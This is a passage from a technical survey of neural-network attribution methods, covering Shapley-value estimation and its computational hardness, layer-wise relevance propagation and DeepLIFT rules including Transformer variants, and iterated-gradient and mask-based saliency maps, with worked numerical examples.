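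A regression over every coalition would need 2ⁿ evaluations, so KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature has 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven, so very small and very large coalitions are the most informative. For a linear model the fit is perfect, and about n suitable coalitions are enough. Joint effects between features act like noise in the fit, so a strongly nonlinear network needs many more coalitions. Ancona and colleagues warn that adding a lasso penalty, which pushes small scores to zero, introduces bias.

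### Passing distributions through a network

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), the method that Ancona and colleagues propose, replaces random sampling with a calculation inside the network. Because every coalition size has the same total weight, a Shapley value is the average, over sizes k, of a feature's expected contribution to a random coalition of k other features. For a feature i and a size k, with a baseline of zeros, DASP works as follows:

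1. At each unit in the first layer, compute the mean and variance of the weighted sum that k randomly chosen other features would produce.
2. Treat that sum as normally distributed, and carry its mean and variance through the remaining layers to the output.
3. Do the same with feature i's own term added to the first-layer means.
4. Subtract the first mean output from the second.

The estimated score is the average of these differences over the sizes k. The variance matters because of the nonlinearities. If a ReLU's input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is about 0.40, but propagating only the mean would give 0.

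DASP takes n² network evaluations if it uses every size, or Kn if it uses K evenly spaced sizes. Ancona and colleagues count each evaluation twice because the network processes a variance along with every mean. For 784 pixels and ten sizes, this comes to 15,680 evaluations, about as many as 20 sampled orders require.

Unlike sampling, this method has an error that more evaluations can't remove. The sums are only approximately normal, and the calculation treats the units in a layer as independent although they share the same inputs.

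### Error for a given number of evaluations

Ancona and colleagues compared the estimators by their root mean squared error and by how well they ranked the features. Their smallest test was a network that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from a patient's age, sex and 16 measurements of the voice. With 18 features, they could compute exact Shapley values for 100 test cases, which took 262,144 evaluations each. Even with few coalition sizes, DASP came closer to the exact values than occlusion, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Order sampling and KernelSHAP did better than DASP only with considerably more evaluations.

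The results were similar for a network that detects patterns in DNA sequences of 200 letters, and for one that classifies handwritten digits. Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute, so they were estimated by sampling feature orders until the scores settled. This took about 800,000 iterations per DNA sequence, and about 6 million evaluations and four hours for the digit images.

KernelSHAP did worse than plain sampling of feature orders on the digits, although Lundberg and Lee had reported that it needs fewer evaluations for similar accuracy. Ancona and colleagues suspect that its linear model is the cause, which is plausible because joint effects add noise to the regression. A user can't assume that either estimator is better for every network.

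In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) were able to test estimators against exact values on networks with larger inputs. LeverageSHAP, which samples coalitions for the regression by a different rule, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR, another recent estimator, was accurate on some data sets and poor on others. Earlier tests on tree models had not made this weakness obvious. Boetius and colleagues also point out that a single run of an estimator does not indicate its variance.

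### Why exact values are hard to compute

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that if the features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. It is at least as hard because the Shapley values sum to f(x) minus the average output, so anyone who has them can work out the average.

For the other direction, suppose each feature keeps its actual value with probability q and otherwise takes a random value. The features are still independent, so this is another average of the same kind. It is a weighted sum of the values of coalitions of every size, with weights that depend on q. Computing it for n + 1 different values of q gives n + 1 linear equations, whose solution is the total value of the coalitions of each size. Doing this once with feature i present and once with it absent gives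 its Shapley value.

The average output is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. But for logistic regression, computing it is #P-hard, even if all inputs are equally likely. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. A network with sigmoid units is at least as hard, since each unit is a logistic regression.

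How hard Shapley values are to compute depends on which output the user explains. The logit of a logistic regression is linear, so its Shapley values follow directly from the coefficients, but converting the logit to a probability makes the problem hard. If a tree ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values, but if the trees vote and the ensemble returns the winning class, the problem becomes hard.

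Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare the ways of filling in absent features. "Polynomial" in the table below means that the time grows as a power of the size of the problem, rather than exponentially:

| Model | Fixed baseline | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | polynomial | polynomial | hard unless features are independent |
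| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | hard | hard | hard |
| Sigmoid networks | hard | hard | hard |
| Recurrent ReLU networks | hard | hard | hard |

Computing Shapley values with conditional removal can be hard even when the model is trivial. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that it is #P-hard for a model that returns one of its features, with the training data as the distribution. Computing that model's average output takes only one pass through the data.

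Shapley values can still be hard to compute for neural networks when the baseline is fixed. The proof by Marzouk and colleagues uses weighted voting, where a proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. If three parties have 3, 3 and 1 votes and the quota is 6, the party with one vote never affects the result. Deciding whether a given party ever matters is known to be hard. A network can compute the result of such a vote, with the parties as its features, and a party's Shapley value is then zero only if it never matters. So for some networks, even telling whether a feature has any effect on any coalition is hard.

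*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) examines what makes Shapley values hard to compute for binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. The computation takes polynomial time if layer width is bounded, but stays hard if only depth is bounded. Width is therefore the main obstacle, although most networks in use are neither binarised nor narrow.

### Exact values for a particular network

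These results concern the worst case, and a given network may be easier. VeriSHAP, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each Shapley value and tightens them until they meet. It splits the coalitions into those that contain a chosen feature and those that don't, then splits the resulting groups again. For each group, it bounds the possible marginal contributions using methods developed to prove that a network is safe against small input changes. It stops splitting a group once that group's bounds coincide.

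For f = x₁x₂ + x₃, the algorithm can find the score of x₁ with a single split on whether x₂ is present. The feature x₁ contributes 1 to every coalition that contains x₂ and 0 to all others. Each group has half the weight, so the score is 1/2, and the algorithm never has to consider x₃ separately.

On tabular data, VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 25 features. Plain enumeration was faster up to about 20 features, after which it ran out of memory. For a data set with 60 features, VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to bound every score to within 10% of the network's output, but it couldn't bound them to within 1%. On three data sets with fewer than 60 features, it found no tight bounds. The running time also depended on the activation function. On one data set, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a tanh network.

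### Inputs that the network never saw

Most coalitions are unlike real data. Shapley values give every coalition size equal weight, so half the weight falls on coalitions that keep between a quarter and three quarters of the features. For a photograph with a black baseline, these coalitions are images with black pixels scattered throughout, so the scores depend largely on inputs where the network may behave arbitrarily.

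Shapley values can give credit to a feature that never affects the output on real data. Suppose x₃ and x₄ record the same fact, so they are equal in all real data. A model returns x₁ when x₃ = x₄ and x₂ otherwise, so its output on real data is always x₁. We compute Shapley values at (1, 1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, averaging over all orders of adding the features. In a third of these orders, exactly one of x₃ and x₄ comes before x₂, so adding x₂ raises the output by 1. As a result, x₂ gets a score of 1/3 and x₁ gets only 2/3.

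If there are ten duplicated pairs and the model switches to x₂ whenever any pair disagrees, x₁ gets an attribution of 0.10 and x₂ gets 0.90. Someone could exploit this to hide a model's use of x₁. Sarpong and Commey list unrealistic perturbations and deliberate manipulation among the known failures of attribution methods.

The Shapley values in this example are exact and correctly describe the model on all sixteen combinations of features. More sampling wouldn't help a user who wants to know how the model treats real records, but conditional removal would avoid impossible records.

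### Grouping features

A user can reduce the number of coalitions by switching groups of features on and off together. For images, LIME groups neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels and replaces an absent patch with the average of its surroundings. Sixteen patches form 65,536 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. In one test, Boetius and colleagues divided a digit image into an 8 × 8 grid. The 64 patches still formed more than 10¹⁹ coalitions, but VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds because the output was constant over many of the coalitions.

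Grouping features can also prevent some impossible inputs. If x₃ and x₄ in the previous example always switch together, they never disagree, so the model behaves as it does on real data and x₁ gets the whole score of 1. For this reason, columns that encode the same fact belong in one group, as do the coordinates of a word vector.

However, grouping features also changes the scores of features outside the group. For f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), each feature gets 1/3. If x₁ and x₂ form a group, there are only two players, so the group and x₃ each get 1/2, even though the model and input are unchanged. A map of patches therefore depends on where the patch borders are, and a patch's score may not equal the sum of its pixels' scores.

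A group's score also doesn't show how each member contributes. If one pixel raises the output by 3 and its neighbour lowers it by 3, a patch that contains both gets 0, the same as a patch that has no effect on the output. To reduce the number of evaluations, a user might start with large patches and divide only the ones with high scores, but this would miss both pixels.

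## Propagating relevance backward layer by layer

Relevance propagation takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, while integrated gradients usually take tens or hundreds of passes and Shapley estimates can take thousands. The backward pass starts from the output score, and each neuron divides its score among the neurons that feed into it, until the scores reach the input features. The resulting map depends on the rule for dividing the scores, and researchers have proposed many.

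### Dividing a neuron's score

Suppose neuron k has a score, or relevance, of Rₖ. It receives the activations aᵢ of the layer below through the weights wᵢₖ. LRP-0, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), gives neuron i the amount

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

which is Rₖ multiplied by i's share of the total input to k. The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the amounts it gets from all the neurons it feeds. Each neuron passes on exactly what it received, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues call this conservation. The rule uses no derivatives, so it also works for activation functions with jumps.

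Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, so many rules qualify. They also show that conservation alone is not enough. For a linear classifier, dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution conserves relevance. But every feature then gets a score with the same sign as the output, so none can count against the prediction.

LRP-0 keeps the sign of each contribution. In one test, Bach and colleagues gave a digit classifier a handwritten 2 and explained its negative score for the class "6". The lower part of the digit received positive relevance, but the arc at the top, which a 6 doesn't have, received strongly negative relevance.

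A small network shows the arithmetic:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂), f = h₁ + h₂.

At the input (2, 1), h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 5 and their relevances are 4 and 1. The contributions to h₁ are 4 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias, which here takes a share like any other input. They add up to 4, the relevance of h₁, so the shares equal the contributions. The contributions to h₂ are −2 from x₁ and 3 from x₂, which add up to 1, so x₁ gets −2 and x₂ gets 3. In total, x₁ gets 2, x₂ gets 4 and the bias gets −1. These scores equal gradient times input, as they always do in a ReLU network when the biases take their share.

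### The epsilon and alpha-beta rules

When a neuron's contributions nearly cancel, the denominator in LRP-0 is close to zero and the shares become very large. The epsilon rule adds a small positive number ε to the denominator's absolute value. A neuron with total input z then passes on only |z|/(|z| + ε) of its relevance, and the rest is lost. With ε = 1, h₁ passes on 80% of its relevance, while h₂, whose contributions largely cancel, passes on only 50%.

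The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ₖ = (α · pᵢₖ/Pₖ − β · nᵢₖ/Nₖ) Rₖ.

Here pᵢₖ is the contribution aᵢwᵢₖ if it is positive, nᵢₖ is its size if it is negative, and Pₖ and Nₖ are the totals, including the bias. Setting α − β = 1 conserves relevance if the neuron has contributions of both signs. If all are positive, the second term vanishes and the neuron passes on α times its relevance.

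In the table, the output unit divides its score of 5 by LRP-0, and only the rule for the hidden units changes:

| Rule for the hidden units | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 5.4 | 3.6 | −4 | 0 |

LRP-0 ranks x₂ first, while both versions of the alpha-beta rule rank x₁ first, so the choice of rule alone can decide which feature looks more important. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 5 to 3, and each has a Shapley value of 2.5 with a zero baseline.

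Users often combine rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* explains tissue classifiers with the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the final, fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The early rules were largely heuristic. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derive some of them from a Taylor expansion. They expand a function around a root, a nearby point x̃ where the function is zero, and give feature i the score

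(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̃).

Finding a suitable root for a whole network requires a slow search that may fail. Montavon and colleagues instead expand each ReLU unit separately, because a root is easy to find for a single unit, and work backward through the layers.

The rule depends on where one looks for the root. If the inputs can't be negative, as when they come from ReLUs below, Montavon and colleagues start from a point where every input with a positive weight is zero and move in a straight line towards the actual input. For h₂, this line runs from (2, 0) to (2, 1), and −x₁ + 3x₂ reaches zero at (2, 2/3). x₁ gets 0 because it is the same at the root and the input, while x₂ gets 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1. For h₁, the root is (0.4, 0.2) and the scores are 3.2 and 0.8, so each unit in effect has its own baseline. Adding the scores from both units gives 3.2 for x₁ and 1.8 for x₂, which matches the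 alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, also known as the z⁺ rule.

Other input ranges lead to other rules. If inputs can take any value, choosing the nearest root gives each input relevance in proportion to its squared weight. For pixels with a known minimum and maximum, a third rule, z^B, uses both limits.

Montavon and colleagues tested these rules on a network with one hidden layer, trained on pairs of handwritten digits to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Squared gradients assigned considerable relevance to the border of the image, which contained no information. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root lost a large part of the output score. The z^B rule conserved the score and matched the digits well, although its maps were blurred.

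The theory makes strong assumptions. It requires biases to be zero or negative, which guarantees that each unit has a root, and Montavon and colleagues trained their test network under this restriction. In deeper networks, a hidden unit's relevance depends on the layers above it and has no simple formula, so they approximate it with a model that has the form of a single layer.

The rules derived this way also never produce a negative score, which amounts to assuming that the input contains no evidence against the class. Ancona and colleagues found that this assumption didn't hold for their tasks. The z⁺ rule would not have shown the top of the 2 as evidence against "6".

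### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT distributes the change in output from a baseline x′ to the input x, f(x) − f(x′), across the input features, rather than the output itself. It replaces each nonlinearity's slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

In the example network with a baseline of (0, 0), the value inside h₁ rises from −1 to 4 while h₁ rises from 0 to 4, so the ratio is 4/5. For h₂, both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. Multiplying the weights and ratios along each route gives

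- x₁: 2 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 1.2
- x₂: 1 × (1 × 0.8 + 3) = 3.8

and the scores add up to 5 with nothing left for the bias. Integrated gradients give the same result, because h₁ is active for exactly four fifths of the straight line. The two methods always agree for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, but they can differ when nonlinear layers are stacked.

DeepLIFT also handles saturation. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's output changes by half as much as its input, so DeepLIFT attributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to x, which is the whole change in f. LRP-0 assigns no relevance to x because the ReLU is inactive at x = 2, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1.

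Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well, especially for simple models, but failed on recurrent networks that multiply activations. They use the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) to show why. At (3, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the output rises from 0 to 2. The ordinary chain rule multiplies each factor's change by the full value of the other factor, so each feature gets a score of 2 and the scores add up to 4 rather than 2.

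DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed as a fast approximation to Shapley values, builds on DeepLIFT. Its software version repeats the DeepLIFT calculation for many baselines from the data and averages the scores. In the example network, a baseline of (2, 0) gives scores of 0 and 2. Averaging these with the scores for (0, 0) gives 0.6 and 2.9, which add up to 3.5, the output of 5 minus the average baseline output of 1.5. The exact Shapley values for the same two baselines average 1.25 and 2.25. DeepSHAP therefore gets the total right but divides it wrongly between the inputs, and using more baselines won't remove this kind of error.

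### Cost

Regardless of the number of features, LRP needs one forward pass and one backward pass, and DeepLIFT needs one more forward pass for the baseline. DeepSHAP multiplies the computation by the number of baselines.

Both methods are also easy to program, because in Ancona and colleagues' formulation they only require changing the gradient of each nonlinearity in standard software. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes relevance for a forecasting Transformer in a similar way. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP rules directly to the graph of operations that the software already builds to compute gradients, so new code isn't needed for each architecture.

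### Equal functions, different scores

The main objection to these methods is that two networks can compute the same function and still get different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

When x₁ is at least 1, both subtract 1 and ReLU(x₂) from x₁ before the outer ReLU. When x₁ is below 1, the value inside the outer ReLU is zero or negative, so both networks output 0. At (3, 1), both output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0) for the methods that need one, the scores for x₁ and x₂ are:

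| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, with no share for biases | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-0, with a share for biases | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

DeepLIFT differs because it uses only the two endpoints of the line. In g, the input to the outer ReLU starts at 0, falls to −1/3 and then rises to 1, so the unit is inactive for half of the line. But the ratio of the unit's output change to its input change is 1, as if it had been active throughout. In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises steadily from −1 to 1, and the ratio is correctly 0.5.

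If the biases receive a share of the relevance, LRP-0 is consistent here because it equals gradient times input, and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. But these scores add up to 2 when the output is 1. If the biases receive no relevance, the features' scores add up to the output but depend on how the network is built.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training could reach either of two equivalent sets of weights, depending on the random starting point. It would be odd for an explanation to depend on which set training reached.

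One answer is that f and g work differently inside. In g, a hidden unit compares x₁ with 1 before x₂ has any effect, while in f the comparison involves both features together. Someone inspecting a particular network may want the scores to reflect this difference. RelP, for instance, uses LRP to score the internal components of language models. But the argument is much weaker for a loan applicant, because both networks would make the same decision for any applicant.

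It also doesn't justify every difference. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. A common rule for products gives each factor half of the relevance. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the scores are 6, 6 and 12, but if it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they are 12, 6 and 6. The scores therefore depend on the position of the brackets, which users are unlikely to want explained. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each factor 8 either way.

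### Relevance as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) argues that an attribution method should explain the route through the network. With α = 1 and β = 0, the alpha-beta rule describes a random walk. In the example network, a walker starts at the output and moves to h₁ with probability 4/5 or to h₂ with probability 1/5. From h₁, it moves to x₁ with probability 4/5 or to x₂ with probability 1/5, and from h₂ it always moves to x₂. The walker therefore ends at x₁ with probability 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.64, and multiplying this by the output of 5 gives x₁ a score of 3.2.

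To handle negative weights, the game adds a second player, who takes over the turn whenever the walk follows a negative weight. A feature's score is the difference between the weighted visits on the two players' turns. The paper proves that one such game yields the gradient and another yields the whole alpha-beta family for ReLU networks. Montavon and colleagues had not derived the general alpha-beta rule. In the game, ε is an option to stop early, which explains why relevance disappears under the epsilon rule.

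The framework also suggests new rules, such as lowering a "temperature" setting to concentrate the walk on the strongest routes. One of the new rules located objects better than all the competing methods on ViT-B/16, an image Transformer, although localisation is a lenient test.

The paper also measures the distance between the routes of two networks. This measure could distinguish a trained network from one with randomised weights even when their pixel maps looked similar. That supports the claim that the routes contain information missing from the map, but it doesn't show that the map describes the function correctly.

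### Attention, softmax and normalisation

In a Transformer, LRP needs separate rules for multiplying activations together, applying a softmax to attention scores and normalising activations. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied LRP only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLP blocks, the other main component.

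Ali and colleagues' remedy, called conservative propagation (CP-LRP), holds the attention weights and LayerNorm divisors constant. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged.

An attention head multiplies the attention weights A by the value vectors V, which carry information from the tokens. CP-LRP assigns all the relevance to V. AttnLRP splits it equally between A and V, which prevents the double counting that occurs when DeepLIFT is applied to products. AttnLRP then passes A's half back through the softmax to the attention logits Z, and divides each logit's relevance equally between the query and the key, the two vectors whose product is the logit. Unlike CP-LRP, AttnLRP can therefore credit a token for redirecting attention.

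The softmax rule in AttnLRP comes from a Taylor expansion around the current logits:

R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ Σⱼ R(Aⱼ)).

If two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If those weights have relevance scores of 1 and 0, the logits get 0.24 and 0, and about three quarters of the relevance goes to the constant term of the expansion. Adding 1 to both logits leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the logits' relevance scores to 0.36 and −0.12, so the scores again depend on the implementation.

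Transformers also need information about token order. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier rules ignored this positional information, so part of the relevance was lost. If the model adds a position vector P to a token vector E at the input, their method divides the relevance between P and E in proportion to their values. Many current language models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. For these models, the method assigns relevance to the rotations in every layer.

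Bakish and colleagues report better results than AttnLRP in text and image tests, including some with the language model LLaMA 3. In some cases, positional relevance alone did better than the earlier methods. But their final score for each token adds up only the positive parts, so the scores no longer sum to the output and can't show evidence against a prediction.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

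You et al. tested whether LRP can predict the effect of removing one token or pixel, which leave-one-out (also called occlusion) measures directly.

Their first experiment tested whether the order of multiplication matters in practice. They built two attention networks without a softmax, one computing (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices. The networks had the same weights and classified small digit images with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. An ordinary Transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering, and the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be there.

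The second experiment used BERT, a 12-layer language model, to classify film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). The removal score in the table is the model's average output when tokens are removed one by one from least to most relevant, minus its average output when they are removed from most to least relevant. A higher score is better. Attention rollout, one of the methods compared, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers.

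| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On the short sentences, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP. When You and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in only some layers, agreement improved most when they did so in the middle and later layers. They attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on local slopes. If several logits are large but similar, those slopes can entirely miss the effect of removing a token. But CP-LRP also avoids the equal split between A and V, so the comparison doesn't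 fully isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

The low correlations don't necessarily mean LRP is wrong. On IMDB, both versions of LRP had about twice the removal score of leave-one-out itself. A long review often contains many words with the same sentiment, so removing any one of them may have little effect even if the prediction depends on them as a group. You et al. caution that they tested only BERT and a small attention network, and that masking a token may produce an input unlike the training data.

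### Single-cell models

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) used LRP to examine Transformers trained on the gene activity of individual cells. They trained linear classifiers on the outputs of two model families, Cell2Sentence and scGPT, to identify cell types in about 61,000 blood samples and 61,000 brain samples. They then checked whether the genes with the highest relevance were known markers of the predicted type.

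Relevance scores identified marker genes better than chance and much better than ranking genes by how active they were. For 22 blood cell subtypes, the scores identified these genes more reliably when the prediction was correct. This suggests that the classifiers use biologically meaningful genes, although agreement with known biology doesn't prove that a score reflects what the model computes.

Cell2Sentence receives a cell's genes as a list, with the most active first. Relevance was highest near the start of the list and declined steadily. The model could be favouring early positions, or the most active genes could be the most informative. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say that this pattern alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

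They also simulated cells with 128 genes so that they could compare relevance with regulatory links they knew exactly. A version of scGPT learned to predict how switching one gene up or down would affect the others. Its predictions usually matched the correct intervention, but its error over all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for always predicting the average response. So even a perfect attribution would describe a model that had only partly learned the system. They compared the model with randomly weighted networks to separate what it had learned from the effects of its architecture, and their conclusions depended strongly on this choice of comparison.

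## Changing the input step by step

Relevance propagation explains an image without altering it, whereas Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021, revised in 2023) produce nonlinear saliency maps by altering the image repeatedly. Each change depends on the gradient at the current image, and the pixels that remain sharp make up the map.

The procedure resembles two techniques that Simonyan and colleagues presented side by side: a map from the gradient at a photograph, and an artificial picture of a class made by optimisation. For a chosen class, Rosenzweig and colleagues repeat these steps:

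1. Compute the gradient of the class output with respect to every pixel.
2. Blur the pixels whose gradients fall below a threshold.
3. Push the other pixels along their gradients, to raise the output.
4. Clip any value that has left the valid range.
5. Recompute the gradient at the altered image and start again.

The share of blurred pixels grows during the procedure, reaching up to 95% in the published examples. The procedure doesn't generally converge, so it keeps the best point on the trajectory.

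### Three steps on four pixels

Take a picture with the pixel values (0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2) and a network that computes

f = x₁x₂ + 0.4x₃ + 0.1x₄.

The gradients are x₂, x₁, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose blurring sets a pixel to 0.4, the mean of the original picture, and each push adds half the gradient. The first step blurs the pixel with the smallest gradient, the second blurs the two pixels with the smallest gradients, and the third blurs the three pixels with the smallest gradients.

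| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| After step 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| Gradient | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| After step 2 | 0.975 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.18 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0.975 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| After step 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

At first x₂ has a smaller gradient than x₃. But x₁ and x₂ are multiplied together, so brightening either one increases the other's gradient, and after one step x₂'s gradient is larger than x₃'s. The third step blurs x₂ and the output drops. The best point is therefore the one after step 2, and the map consists of x₁ and x₂.

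If we reuse the first gradient throughout, the ranking of the pixels never changes. Blurring removes x₄ first, then x₂, then x₃, so the remaining pixels are always the highest-ranked in the ordinary gradient map. Until clipping begins, each remaining pixel's value has also changed in proportion to its first gradient. The procedure then adds no information to the gradient map.

The third step also shows why the output need not settle. A small enough push uphill raises the output, but blurring doesn't follow the slope and can undo that gain. If a pixel saturates as it brightens, its slope can fall below the threshold, making it one of the next pixels to be removed.

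### What happened on photographs

Rosenzweig and colleagues tried the method on five ImageNet networks. They illustrated it on the Xception network with eight photographs, drawing maps for the two classes that the network ranked highest for each photograph. They judge that their maps agree with linear ones on simple problems where the linear maps are correct, and pick out more specific features on complex images.

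Two of the photographs also appear with gradient, SmoothGrad, occlusion and Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM combines the activations of a late layer using class-specific gradients. One photograph shows two dogs, and Xception gave "English springer" 99.98% and "Border collie" 0.01%. The other shows a hummingbird, with 99.85% for "hummingbird" and 0.06% for "whistle". These cases are useful because a map that looks the same for both classes can't explain why the network preferred one.

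The share of the image that had to be blurred before the chosen class dominated ranged from 5–10% to 75–95%. The procedure brightens or darkens the remaining pixels at the same time, so the share doesn't measure the effect of blurring alone. A small share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the class was already nearly visible.

### Evidence that wasn't there

Changing pixels along the gradient is also a way to make adversarial perturbations. If the procedure makes the network classify a hummingbird as a whistle with high confidence, the map may show where pixel changes most easily raise the whistle score, rather than anything in the photograph that resembles a whistle. The same doubt applies to the Border collie, although real evidence for that class is more plausible because the picture contains a second dog.

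The four-pixel example has this problem even without a strange class. Relative to a black picture, x₃ contributes 0.2 of the original output of 0.40, and integrated gradients give x₁ and x₂ only 0.09 each. The iterated map discards x₃ and keeps the other two because brightening them could raise the output most. It therefore shows which changes could raise the output, but it poorly explains where the original 0.40 came from.

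The map also lacks completeness. Its surviving pixels belong to an image with an output of 1.18, and their scores need not add up to the difference in output between the original picture and a baseline. IG2 also builds its path from repeated gradient updates, but it integrates along that path, so its scores do add up to this difference.

Rosenzweig and colleagues partly address the worry about invented evidence. They blurred the pixels that their maps marked as salient and tracked the probabilities of the relevant classes. A clear fall would show that the network uses those pixels, regardless of how the procedure had changed them. However, they tested only a handful of photographs and had no quantitative benchmark, which is too little evidence to prefer these maps to the alternatives.

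### Masks found by optimisation

One can limit the invention by only ever removing content. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a mask m that gives each pixel a value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). They replace removed content with a constant colour, noise or a blur. If x(m) is the resulting image, their "deletion game" minimises

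λ Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) + f(x(m)),

where f is the probability of the class. The search looks for the smallest deletion that destroys the prediction, and λ sets the price of each deleted pixel. The "preservation game" minimises λ Σᵢ mᵢ − f(x(m)) instead, and so looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the prediction.

Fong and Vedaldi describe this as a method of iterated gradients, since each step uses the gradient at the current masked image. If removed pixels are set to black, x(m) is the image multiplied by the mask, and the derivative with respect to mᵢ at the unmasked image is xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ. A search that started from the unmasked image would therefore take its first step along gradient times input. Fong and Vedaldi instead start by blurring a circle in the centre of the image. They use the smallest circle that lowers the score by 99% as much as blurring the whole image would.

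Suppose the mask must keep two pixels of the four-pixel picture and set the others to 0.4. The best choice is to keep x₂ and x₃, which gives an output of 0.48. The gradient map would have kept x₁ and x₃, and the iterated procedure kept x₁ and x₂. The mask drops x₁ because its value, 0.3, is darker than the blurred value that replaces it, and no mask can brighten it to 0.975. The output exceeds the original 0.40, so removing content can also strengthen a prediction.

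### Artefacts and the penalties against them

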